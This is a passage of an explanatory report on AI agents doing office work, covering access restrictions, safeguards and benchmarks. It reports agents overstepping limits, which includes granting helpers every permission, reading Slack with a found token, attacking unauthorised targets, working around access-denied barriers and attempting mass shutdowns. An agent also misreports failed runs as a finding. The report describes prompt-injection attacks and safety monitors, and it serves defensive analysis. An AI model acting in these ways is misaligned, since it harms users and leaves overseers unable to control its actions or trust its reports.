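Makers of business software can also restrict the connectors that outside agents use. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, changed its terms so that outside companies could no longer copy messages in bulk, keep long-term copies of them or use them to train language models. Slack also limited many commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request a minute when reading conversations, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an agent would need ten hours to read 9,000 messages. Apps that a customer builds for its own use were exempt.

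Salesforce presented the change as protection for customers' data. It has a point, because a copy held outside Slack may still contain a message after the sender has deleted it, or after an employee has lost the right to read it. Slack offered a search function instead, which lets an outside AI product look up messages when it needs them without storing them.

Glean, a company whose AI product searches all of a customer's workplace software, told its customers that the new terms would hamper their use of their own data. Glean relied on keeping an index of the messages, and Salesforce sells AI search and agents that compete with it. Salesforce could have written these terms only for security or to hold back a rival. A fairer test is whether Salesforce's own agents have to work within the same limits.

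SAP, whose software runs accounting and supply chains at many large companies, gave a different reason for a similar restriction. In 2024 it told customers that outside programs were not permitted to use one important set of functions for copying data out of its systems. SAP had designed the functions for its own software and said it might change them without notice. Reliability is a sensible concern, since an agent could stop working or miss records after an update.

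But SAP also competes with companies that need the data. Celonis, which analyses business records to find delays and waste, sued SAP in March 2025. It alleged that SAP was using its control over customers' systems to push those customers towards SAP's own product. An outside AI agent that handles a customer's invoices would need much of the same data, though the case isn't about agents.

An agent that works through the screen can avoid a connector's limits by reading the Slack window as the employee does. But this may break the contract if the terms forbid automated use. An employer should therefore check the terms for on-screen use as well as those for the connector.

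### Laws that require access

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, however, can limit when the largest technology companies may refuse access. Its list of operating systems includes Windows, Android and the iPhone's iOS, but not macOS. The maker of a listed system must give competitors free access to the same features its own services use, although it may take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the system's security.

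In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI on Android, where Google's Gemini can use features that rival assistants can't. A competing agent would want a feature like Gemini's screen automation. But even full access to Android wouldn't oblige the payroll company to accept the agent in its app.

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, is more relevant to the clerk's problem. It requires providers of cloud software to offer open interfaces, so that customers can move their data to another provider or use two services together. That may help an employer get its records out of a payroll system, but it is much less clear that the Act gives an agent the right to enter overtime there.

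Banking has the strongest rule against refusing access. In the EU, a bank must let a licensed company read a customer's payment account, or start a payment from it, if the customer agrees. The bank can refuse for reasons such as suspected fraud, but not just because it would prefer customers to use its own app. The company must identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate.

Under this rule the customer's permission outweighs the bank's preference, but only for licensed companies and payment accounts. A start-up offering an agent would need a licence or a licensed partner. An employer that wants an agent to use its payroll site has no such right, and would do better to get the payroll company's written permission when it next renews the contract.

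## Why not give an agent the same access as the employee?

An agent with a payroll clerk's full access could do any of the clerk's work without waiting for permission, but it could also send every salary to the wrong bank account. It might do this by mistake, by going beyond what the clerk asked, or by following instructions that somebody planted in an email. Employers can narrow the agent's access, have it ask before important actions, or have another AI model check what it does. These safeguards all take time or block some legitimate work, so the right amount of access depends on how much damage the agent could do and how easily someone could undo it.

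### Harmful mistakes

*OSWORLD 2.0* checked some of its tasks for harmful side effects. In one task, the agent had to upload a software project to GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. The agent uploaded the project, but it also published a settings file containing a secret key to an online service. Anyone who could open the project could then have used the key.

In an audio-mixing task, an agent detected that the disk had only about 398 MB free. It downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk, which can crash programs and stop people from saving their work. Another agent responded to an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice by repeatedly forcing the program to close, ignoring the warnings about recovering documents.

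Tighter permissions might not have prevented these mistakes. An agent allowed to upload a project can normally upload every file in it, including the one with the key. The cases come from tests of older models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and don't establish how often such mistakes happen.

### Doing more than the user asked

A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a user who asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing software tests and add the fixes to the project once certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task-tracking services, and turned off the setting that made it ask before each action. Another user wanted to know why a program was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the program's secret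 token and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

Both cases come from a simulation in which OpenAI had Astra redo the last part of 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, while another model imitated the tools' responses. An AI monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts, or about one in 1,600, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, so it may behave somewhat worse in real work.

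OpenAI's most striking figures come from a much harsher test, which it developed after earlier models seriously overstepped their task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the test, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI chose problems that were extremely difficult or impossible, and put another hidden text in a nearby system that the model had no authority to attack.

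At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that Sol, without the public version's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The system card gives higher figures for Sol, 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort and 59.6% in a later run with a slightly updated test. Astra's rate stayed at zero, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

OpenAI acknowledges that a zero on such an unusual test does not show that Astra will respect every limit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a less reassuring result from a simulation of difficult security problems. Astra attacked simulated systems outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so the institute isn't sure how it would act in reality.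 Still, the difference suggests that it is useful for employers to state even obvious limits.

Another OpenAI test, closer to office work, starts just after the agent hits a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly in situations where little was at stake. An agent that can't open the payroll folder might, for example, search for copies of its files elsewhere, and it is more likely to find them if it has the clerk's full access.

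OpenAI also has a safety test for computer use that measures how often a model causes an outcome the user wouldn't want. The scores were 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Sol. The system card describes tests of this kind in messaging, email, web, project-management and sales applications. The instructions are ambiguous, the permissions are complicated and some items are easy to confuse, but every task can be completed safely. Bad outcomes include unauthorised payments, leaked data and destructive actions.

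OpenAI selected the tasks because they were likely to cause trouble, so 2.4% is not the rate to expect in an ordinary office. It also tested its competitors' models itself, in a simple harness without the protections OpenAI's customers get. Differences between the companies' tools and safeguards may have affected the scores. The improvement from Sol to Astra is therefore better supported than Astra's lead over Claude.

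### Instructions from somebody else

A supplier's invoice could contain a sentence telling any AI agent that reads it to send the company's salary list to an outside address. A clerk would probably find this strange and ignore it. But a language model receives the clerk's request and the invoice in the same stream of input, and has to work out which parts to obey. Microsoft warns that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, can lead an agent to leak data or install malware. An agent that can read invoices but not salaries could not leak the salary list.

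In one OpenAI test, an agent on a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as disclosing private information or approving unauthorised access. Sol followed these requests in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the requests. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary websites.

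Published rates of successful prompt injection vary widely, partly because they count different things:

| Test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks | Individual attempts that work | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Astra 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, for OpenAI | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts works | GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%, GPT-6 Astra 8.5% |
| OpenAI's test of an always-on agent | Malicious emails that work | None of 16,600 |
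| Trajectory Labs' attacks, for Anthropic | Individual attempts that work, with automatic review on | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, has a benchmark of 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or use a computer. Much of the gap between Astra's 8.5% attack success rate on this benchmark and its 0.21% on OpenAI's own attacks could come from how successes are counted. If each attempt independently had a 0.6% chance of working, at least one of 15 would work about 9% of the time. The rate over many attempts is more relevant to an office mailbox, because an attacker can keep sending emails.

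The Trajectory Labs figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In July, before Astra's release, the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against every model. Anthropic paid for the test but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Both companies' models used the same browser tools, without the protections built into each company's own browser extension. Without automatic review, Sol's rate was 19.03%, while the latest Claude models averaged 0.09%.

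OpenAI's always-on agent, called a dot, runs on Astra and has its own cloud computer. It reads new messages as they arrive, so strangers have many chances to influence it. In OpenAI's test, a third of the emails were malicious, a far higher share than in most mailboxes, and none of the attacks succeeded. Human testers did find weaknesses. OpenAI changed the agent's rules in response, but says that some known problems remain and that exploiting them usually takes an attacker a lot of preparation. All these results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

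### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that a task requires. Microsoft applies this principle to agents on Windows: an agent should never have more rights than the user who started it. Its permissions should also be specific and temporary, and it should have access to sensitive data, such as a credit card number, only for a purpose the user has approved. An agent should therefore have at most the employee's access, and most tasks need much less.

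If the overtime agent can't change bank accounts, it can't redirect anyone's salary, whether through a mistake, overreach or a planted instruction, so the employer doesn't have to predict which of these will happen. Separate accounts and isolated desktops can enforce such limits even when the model behaves badly.

Withdrawing permissions is important for agents that work on one task after another. OpenAI gave its always-on agent a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without notice. The monitor flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe. In a separate test, the agent responded correctly in all 17 cases where its permissions explicitly changed. An employer should therefore withdraw access when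 a task ends, instead of expecting the agent to realise that the access no longer applies.

Restricting an agent's access creates extra administrative work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent in a sandbox as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. If the overtime agent unexpectedly needs the holiday calendar, it has to stop until someone gives it access, so a ten-minute job can take a day. As with installing software, such delays matter most in jobs where the work keeps changing.

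### Confirmation before important actions

An employer can also let the agent reach the payroll site but require it to ask before it changes anything important. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop for the user's approval, for example before a purchase or certain messages. The policy made a large difference to Sol in OpenAI's workplace tests and a small one to Astra:

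| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy reduced unauthorised transactions most, probably because a purchase is an obvious moment to stop and ask. Data leaks are harder to catch this way because an agent may not recognise that a file is confidential, and so have no reason to ask.

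Confirmation also works only if the user reads the question. Approving 60 overtime entries separately, at ten seconds each, takes the clerk ten minutes, perhaps as long as typing them in. A clerk in a hurry will start clicking Approve without looking, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

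Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more approval requests. This is good evidence that frequent requests lead people to approve automatically, although tiredness may have contributed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a clerk handling real salaries. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an alternative to these requests.

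A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. An employer that makes its agents ask permission for everything may therefore end up with less protection if employees can switch the checks off.

People pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Not all of those plan rejections concern safety, since users may want a different approach. The payroll clerk would probably catch more errors by reviewing one list of all 60 entries, with last month's figures beside them, than by answering 60 separate questions.

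### Automatic review

In automatic review, a second AI model checks the agent's actions before they happen. Claude Code's version, auto mode, looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's systems. If it blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

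Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so combining the automatic check with human review would have blocked 943. Auto mode also missed about one in nine commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. It initially missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

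In one case that was stopped inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, somebody asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. A person watching each step might have approved either action if the request appeared among dozens of routine ones.

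Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer helped the less reliable model most. On the computer-use safety test, it cut Sol's score from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. OpenAI found that the reviewer for its always-on agent did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. If the clerk wrote "sort out the overtime", no reviewer could easily tell whether that includes correcting last month's figures.

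Automatic review interrupts people less than confirmation does, but it still blocks some actions. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Each check also uses computation, though Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for it. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to systems a business depends on. In late October it began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps, so the trade-off now also affects users who don't write code.

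Both companies also monitor their agents. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's written reasoning as well as its actions, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than Sol's was, so an employer should not rely on a monitor to detect bad intentions in advance. Highly destructive actions can usually be recognised without knowing the intention behind them, so it makes sense to check those before the agent carries them out.

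### Employees make mistakes too

The payroll clerk also mistypes figures and might believe a fake supplier email, yet the employer gives the clerk an account. OpenAI's published workplace test results include no scores for employees on the same tasks, so they don't show that people would do better than Astra. In Anthropic's experiment, people did much worse than software at spotting dangerous commands.

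Heavy restrictions can also remove the reason for having an agent. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes than others. Some of them may have been more productive anyway, but an agent that keeps stopping would plausibly get less done. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers who hated watching for approval requests, while their company considered it too dangerous to skip them. One engineer, Kai, now uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but returns to approving steps himself when the work affects other teams.

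Many ordinary controls on employees also work for agents. Companies limit payments, keep backups and have a second person approve the payroll because people make mistakes, and agents make them too. An employer can reasonably give an agent broad access to a folder of draft budgets with good backups, because a wrong figure there is easy to correct.

An agent can do more damage than an employee before anybody notices. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down software across about two thousand "pods", groups of programs running on the company's servers, and lined up deletions that would have destroyed AI training work in progress on hundreds of processors. Auto mode stopped it. A payroll clerk who misunderstands an overtime rule may get three entries wrong before asking a colleague, while an agent could make the same mistake for all 60 employees within minutes.

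Even rare overstepping adds up when agents do many tasks. If a company's agents did 10,000 tasks a week and overstepped at the rate in OpenAI's Codex simulation, the company would have about six serious cases a week. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a planted instruction that works on one agent has a good chance of working on others that use the same model and harness, whereas a fake invoice that deceives one clerk may not deceive the next.

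An agent also can't be held accountable as an employee can. A clerk knows that copying the salary list could lead to dismissal or prosecution. An employer can switch an agent off, but can't make it pay for the damage or take it to court. If the agent works under the clerk's name, the clerk may be blamed for something they never saw. Whoever is in charge of the agent therefore needs enough time to check its work.

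## How much office work do agents finish when they are given access?

Results vary widely from test to test. In a benchmark published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated workdays without breaking a company rule. In another benchmark, taken from real work at Epoch AI, the same model fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

In these tests, the researchers supply the files, accounts and tools in advance, so few of the failures come from problems with passwords or permissions. The researchers also assign whole pieces of work, such as a research report or a day of office duties.

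### Would an employer accept the work?

Epoch's staff built a test from their own jobs, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how it worked in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

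*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Epoch graded the work against the requirements it would use for a person, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to AI. Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for changes.

The missing 35% may also be the hardest part, since Hong and colleagues point out that agents could have earned their points on the easier requirements. For example, the agents suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. They did better at coding and data analysis, where tasks are clearly defined. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the graphic was hard to follow. An Epoch designer given the same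 task produced a clean, simple chart.

The task list makes agents look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once agents can do them, agents will always fail the tasks that remain, and their progress will show up in the tasks that were dropped. In February, AI had failed every task that Epoch's Anson Ho took from his own job.

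Hong (2026) tested newer models in a November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which compared the two models in the title with four others. As before, none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general AI capability, so ranking high on ordinary benchmarks did not mean they could do acceptable work. But Epoch is a research group, and its tasks probably demand more judgment than entering invoices.

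The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work. It consists of 240 projects in 23 fields that freelancers had already completed for pay. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept it, with no partial credit.

| Date | Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
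| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July results appeared in the newsletter Import AI (2026), and Anthropic published the November results when it launched Fable 5.2. The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

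Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value, because it succeeded on cheaper ones. According to Scale AI, which helped to create the index, freelancers had earned $143,991 for the 240 projects, and the ones that Manus completed were worth $1,720. If Fable 5.2 also did better on cheap projects, its share by value is below 41.3%.

Many of the projects, such as those in architecture, animation, audio and 3D design, are also unlike office work. Others involve data analysis and web applications. An employer can't tell from the overall score whether Fable 5.2 improved at analysing sales figures or at editing video.

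### Routine work in business software

AutomationBench is closer to what most offices do. Its simulated software covers customer support, sales and finance, according to *AutoBuddy* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses it. OpenAI published these scores in September, alongside results from the broader Agents' Last Exam:

| Model | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% | 48.7% |
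| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 59.3% |

GPT-6 Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench but gained less than six percentage points on Agents' Last Exam. An employer could see the new model as a breakthrough or a modest upgrade, depending on the benchmark. OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort settings, so a company that chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

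*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether an agent can complete a whole day's work at a company. It simulates 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The handbook contains 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

During the nine-hour day, the agent handles routine requests and runs a project that involves several departments. It depends on colleagues for some parts of the project, so it has to ask them in time and use their answers in later steps. For example, it might need finance to approve a budget before purchasing can place an order. New events arrive throughout the day and can change what is most urgent.

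Software then checks the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything the company prohibits. The agent passes only if it completed every required duty and took no prohibited action.

Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). These are strong results, since an agent fails the whole day if it forgets one duty. But with only 56 workdays, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about ±12 percentage points.

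Fable 5.2 still failed three days in ten, and the score doesn't show how serious the failures were. A day would count as failed for either a late reply to a colleague or an unauthorised payment, although the employer would care much more about the payment.

The choice of model also matters a lot. Of the 18 models, 13 passed fewer than 20% of the workdays. A company that reads about Fable 5.2's result and then buys a cheaper agent could easily end up with one of those 13.

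### Partial credit and finished work

Much of the difference between test results comes from how strictly the tests are graded. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, and the agent must piece together facts from thousands of chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the requirements.

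An agent can meet most of a task's requirements and still often fail to finish it. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one. If the chances are independent, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. At 98% per requirement, it finishes 67% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a small gain in reliability can greatly raise scores on a test that counts only fully completed tasks, while barely changing scores on one that gives partial credit.

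A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam from more than 1,500 expert-supplied tasks covering 55 occupations, such as law, finance and manufacturing. The published results are confusing. The College Fix reports that agents including Fable 5 scored below 25%, while Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and harness in June, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 26.2%.

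OpenAI's table lists Fable 5 at 48.7%, almost twice as high. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of figures use different measures, such as fully completed tasks in one and partial credit in the other, or different groups of tasks. Until that is clear, employers can't assume that Astra finishes 59.3% of professional tasks. Agents failed nearly all of the hardest tasks in the Berkeley results, though the two accounts of those results also disagree on the success rate, which is 0% in one and 2.6% in the other.

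### Length, screens and workplace rules

Fable 5.2 passed most of ORGWorld's nine-hour days, while Fable 5.1 finished fewer than half of OSWorld 2.0's much shorter tasks. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, also seen within OSWorld 2.0, in which longer tasks are harder. Some of the difference comes from the newer model, but the kind of work probably matters too. A long day can consist of many short duties, each with a written procedure, while designing one good experiment may take less time and still be harder.

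The tests also differ in how much the agent has to do on the screen. In *AutoBuddy*, agents read and change the simulated workplace only through ready-made tools, so they never have to find a button. Most public tasks in Agents' Last Exam don't depend mainly on the screen either. OSWorld 2.0 is more relevant to a company whose old claims program has no connector, because an agent would have to use that program through the screen.

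Working on screen for a long time is no longer a serious obstacle in itself. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of *Slay the Spire* at the basic difficulty. This strategy card game requires long stretches of clicking without help. But it has fixed rules and the player always knows whether a run succeeded, whereas an agent writing a research report for Epoch has to judge for itself whether the report is good enough.

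Agents doing office work can also fail by breaking workplace rules. A freelancer making an animation has to satisfy a client but usually doesn't have to follow a 29-document handbook. In ORGWorld, an agent can complete all its work and still fail the day because of one prohibited action. *AutoBuddy* bases each simulated employee's access rights on the jobs that person has held, and checks who receives the agent's work as well as whether the facts are right. An agent that emailed salary figures to the whole office should fail this test even if the figures were correct.

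### Failures that more access would not prevent

In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Astra had enough access to run the experiment, but it chose a faulty setting. A careful researcher would have wondered why so many answers were missing, raised the limit and run the experiment again. Broader permissions might have made the mistake worse, since an agent that could publish to Epoch's website could have passed the false finding on to readers.

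An agent doing payroll could make the same mistake. If its searches for some employees' overtime records timed out, it might report that those employees had worked no overtime, and the clerk would receive a list that looked complete but left out their overtime pay.

An agent can also answer a question correctly but leave out what the client most needs to know. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client named Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent correctly replied that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It had the facts to work out that Anna would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, but it didn't mention this. A good accountant would have warned her, because property sales are often delayed.

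*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much agents would gain from better access to information, although its assignments are programming work. Each of the 101 assignments places an agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handover note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests that the software failed at the start and should pass when finished, but they completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

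Xuan also tried giving agents the complete requirements at the start. For GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, this raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points but did not change the share of assignments completed.

Other results from the same study suggest why. Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues knew. When a colleague put off answering, agents did not ask again. They also left work unfinished after learning what it required, and 31% of the requirements they reported as done failed their tests.

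## How far does limited access hold back the automation of office work?

Limited access can make an agent useless for a job that an employee does only once, because arranging accounts and permissions may take longer than the job. It matters much less for work that repeats every day, since the employer can arrange the access once and reuse it. After that, the saving depends mostly on how often the agent's work is good enough to use.

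Several well-known forecasts give more weight to factors other than limited access. They differ on whether better agents will solve the access problem and whether agents are good enough yet for it to matter.

### An agent as a remote employee

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that computer use would spare companies most of the work of adapting their systems to AI. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arriving, because it lacked background on the company, couldn't work on anything for long and had no computer. He expected AI companies to fix these limits by about 2027 and produce a "drop-in remote worker" that would be onboarded like a new employee, message colleagues on Slack and use the company's own software.

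Aschenbrenner also argued that the economic effect of agents could come as a jump. Weaker agents need a lot of tedious preparation, such as new workflows and special links to each program, and a company might still be preparing for one generation of agents when a better one arrives that needs hardly any of this. He conceded that regulation or public choices could slow the change in fields such as medicine and law.

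A remote employee needs access too. IT has to create the accounts, and a manager has to decide which folders to share. Companies do this for every new employee, and they could do much the same for an agent. The comparison works less well for systems that other organizations control. A bank will send a security code to a new employee's phone, and a supplier whose website bans agents will still let the employee use it.

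According to *Computer Using AI is Solved* (Furze, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had "for the most part" solved computer use by September 2026. Leon Furze, a consultant who sells courses on AI, uses an agent in the Chrome browser to manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business administration. The main agent runs on a separate Mac that holds all of Furze's files.

This is good evidence that agents can do such work, but it shows little about access in a large company, because a self-employed consultant owns the computer and accounts and needs nobody's permission to share them.

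Miessler had always expected the drop-in worker to arrive as a product rather than a better model, and in *I Think AGI Just Happened* thinks Anthropic's Claude Tag might be it. If so, integration was what was missing, though Aschenbrenner had expected that work to become unnecessary.

### Why organisations may change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if the technology improves quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing a new AI method, building a useful product with it, and changing how people work.

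The main historical example is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they rearranged their factories around production lines, which also required different training and more freedom for workers. An office would make a similar mistake if it had an agent fill in an expense form in ten minutes but still sent the form through the same three approvals.

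Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having a tool and using it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Furze, who is far more optimistic about the technology, has yet to meet anyone who knows that Microsoft's Edge browser includes an agent. The first two figures are old and concern chatbots, so they can't show how fast companies are adopting agents in 2026.

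Their argument about access is stronger. They point out that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so improving the system can't remove them. For example, doctors face malpractice claims and professional rules whether or not the software gives good advice. Similarly, a more capable agent still can't open a payroll site whose owner refuses agents.

But access depends partly on ability. An employer that limits an agent because it makes mistakes has a reason to relax the limits when mistakes become rare, while a supplier that blocks agents to protect its advertising does not. Better models should therefore lead to wider access inside companies sooner than on other companies' websites.

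The essay gives a hospital example of how a test can hide an access problem. Epic, which makes health-record software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know early enough for the prediction to be useful. Agent benchmarks that start with every account open have a milder form of the same fault.

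### Why ability may still be the main limit

Steelman Labs's blunter explanation, in July 2026, was that agents were so unreliable, slow and expensive that it was easier to do the work yourself. People succeed more than 95% of the time on WebGames, a set of simple tasks that need the reaction time and mouse control of an ordinary web user, while models do far worse. The company blames the standard design, in which one huge model processes a screenshot before every click, and calls larger models and more computation "a dead end". It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it is building a rival system with a separate, faster component to control the mouse.

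The best published completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 roughly doubled between July and September, which counts against the claim of a dead end, although the test conditions differed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted in Import AI such a climb, because scores on the original OSWorld had risen similarly. Steelman Labs may still be right about screens that change quickly.

Epoch AI's explanation fits the newer results better. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact lags because a person still has to find and fix every mistake in partly acceptable work. Once an agent meets all of a task's requirements, people hand the task over. Epoch has begun to do this with its basic charts, where a better model was enough to change how people worked.

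Earlier benchmarks made agents look closer to being useful than they were. *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, an Epoch essay, attributes this partly to researchers underestimating how fast AI would improve. They built cheap, simple substitutes for real work, and models mastered these tests before they could do the work itself.

The gap between tests and office work may amount to a delay. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that models face a "messiness tax" when they move from benchmarks to real work, and that it may shorten the tasks they can handle by a constant factor. To take illustrative numbers, if agents could handle four-hour tasks in tests but only one-hour tasks in offices, and those lengths doubled every six months, offices would be a year behind the tests. Improvement at that rate would soon let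 agents cope with clumsy spreadsheets and missing instructions, but it would not remove a supplier's ban on agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. Their essay describes a "capability-reliability gap" as a major barrier to useful agents. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they helped write, proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. They disagree with Aschenbrenner about what happens once agents are reliable. He expects companies to use them at once, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect years of reorganisation.

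### Ten chances to get stuck

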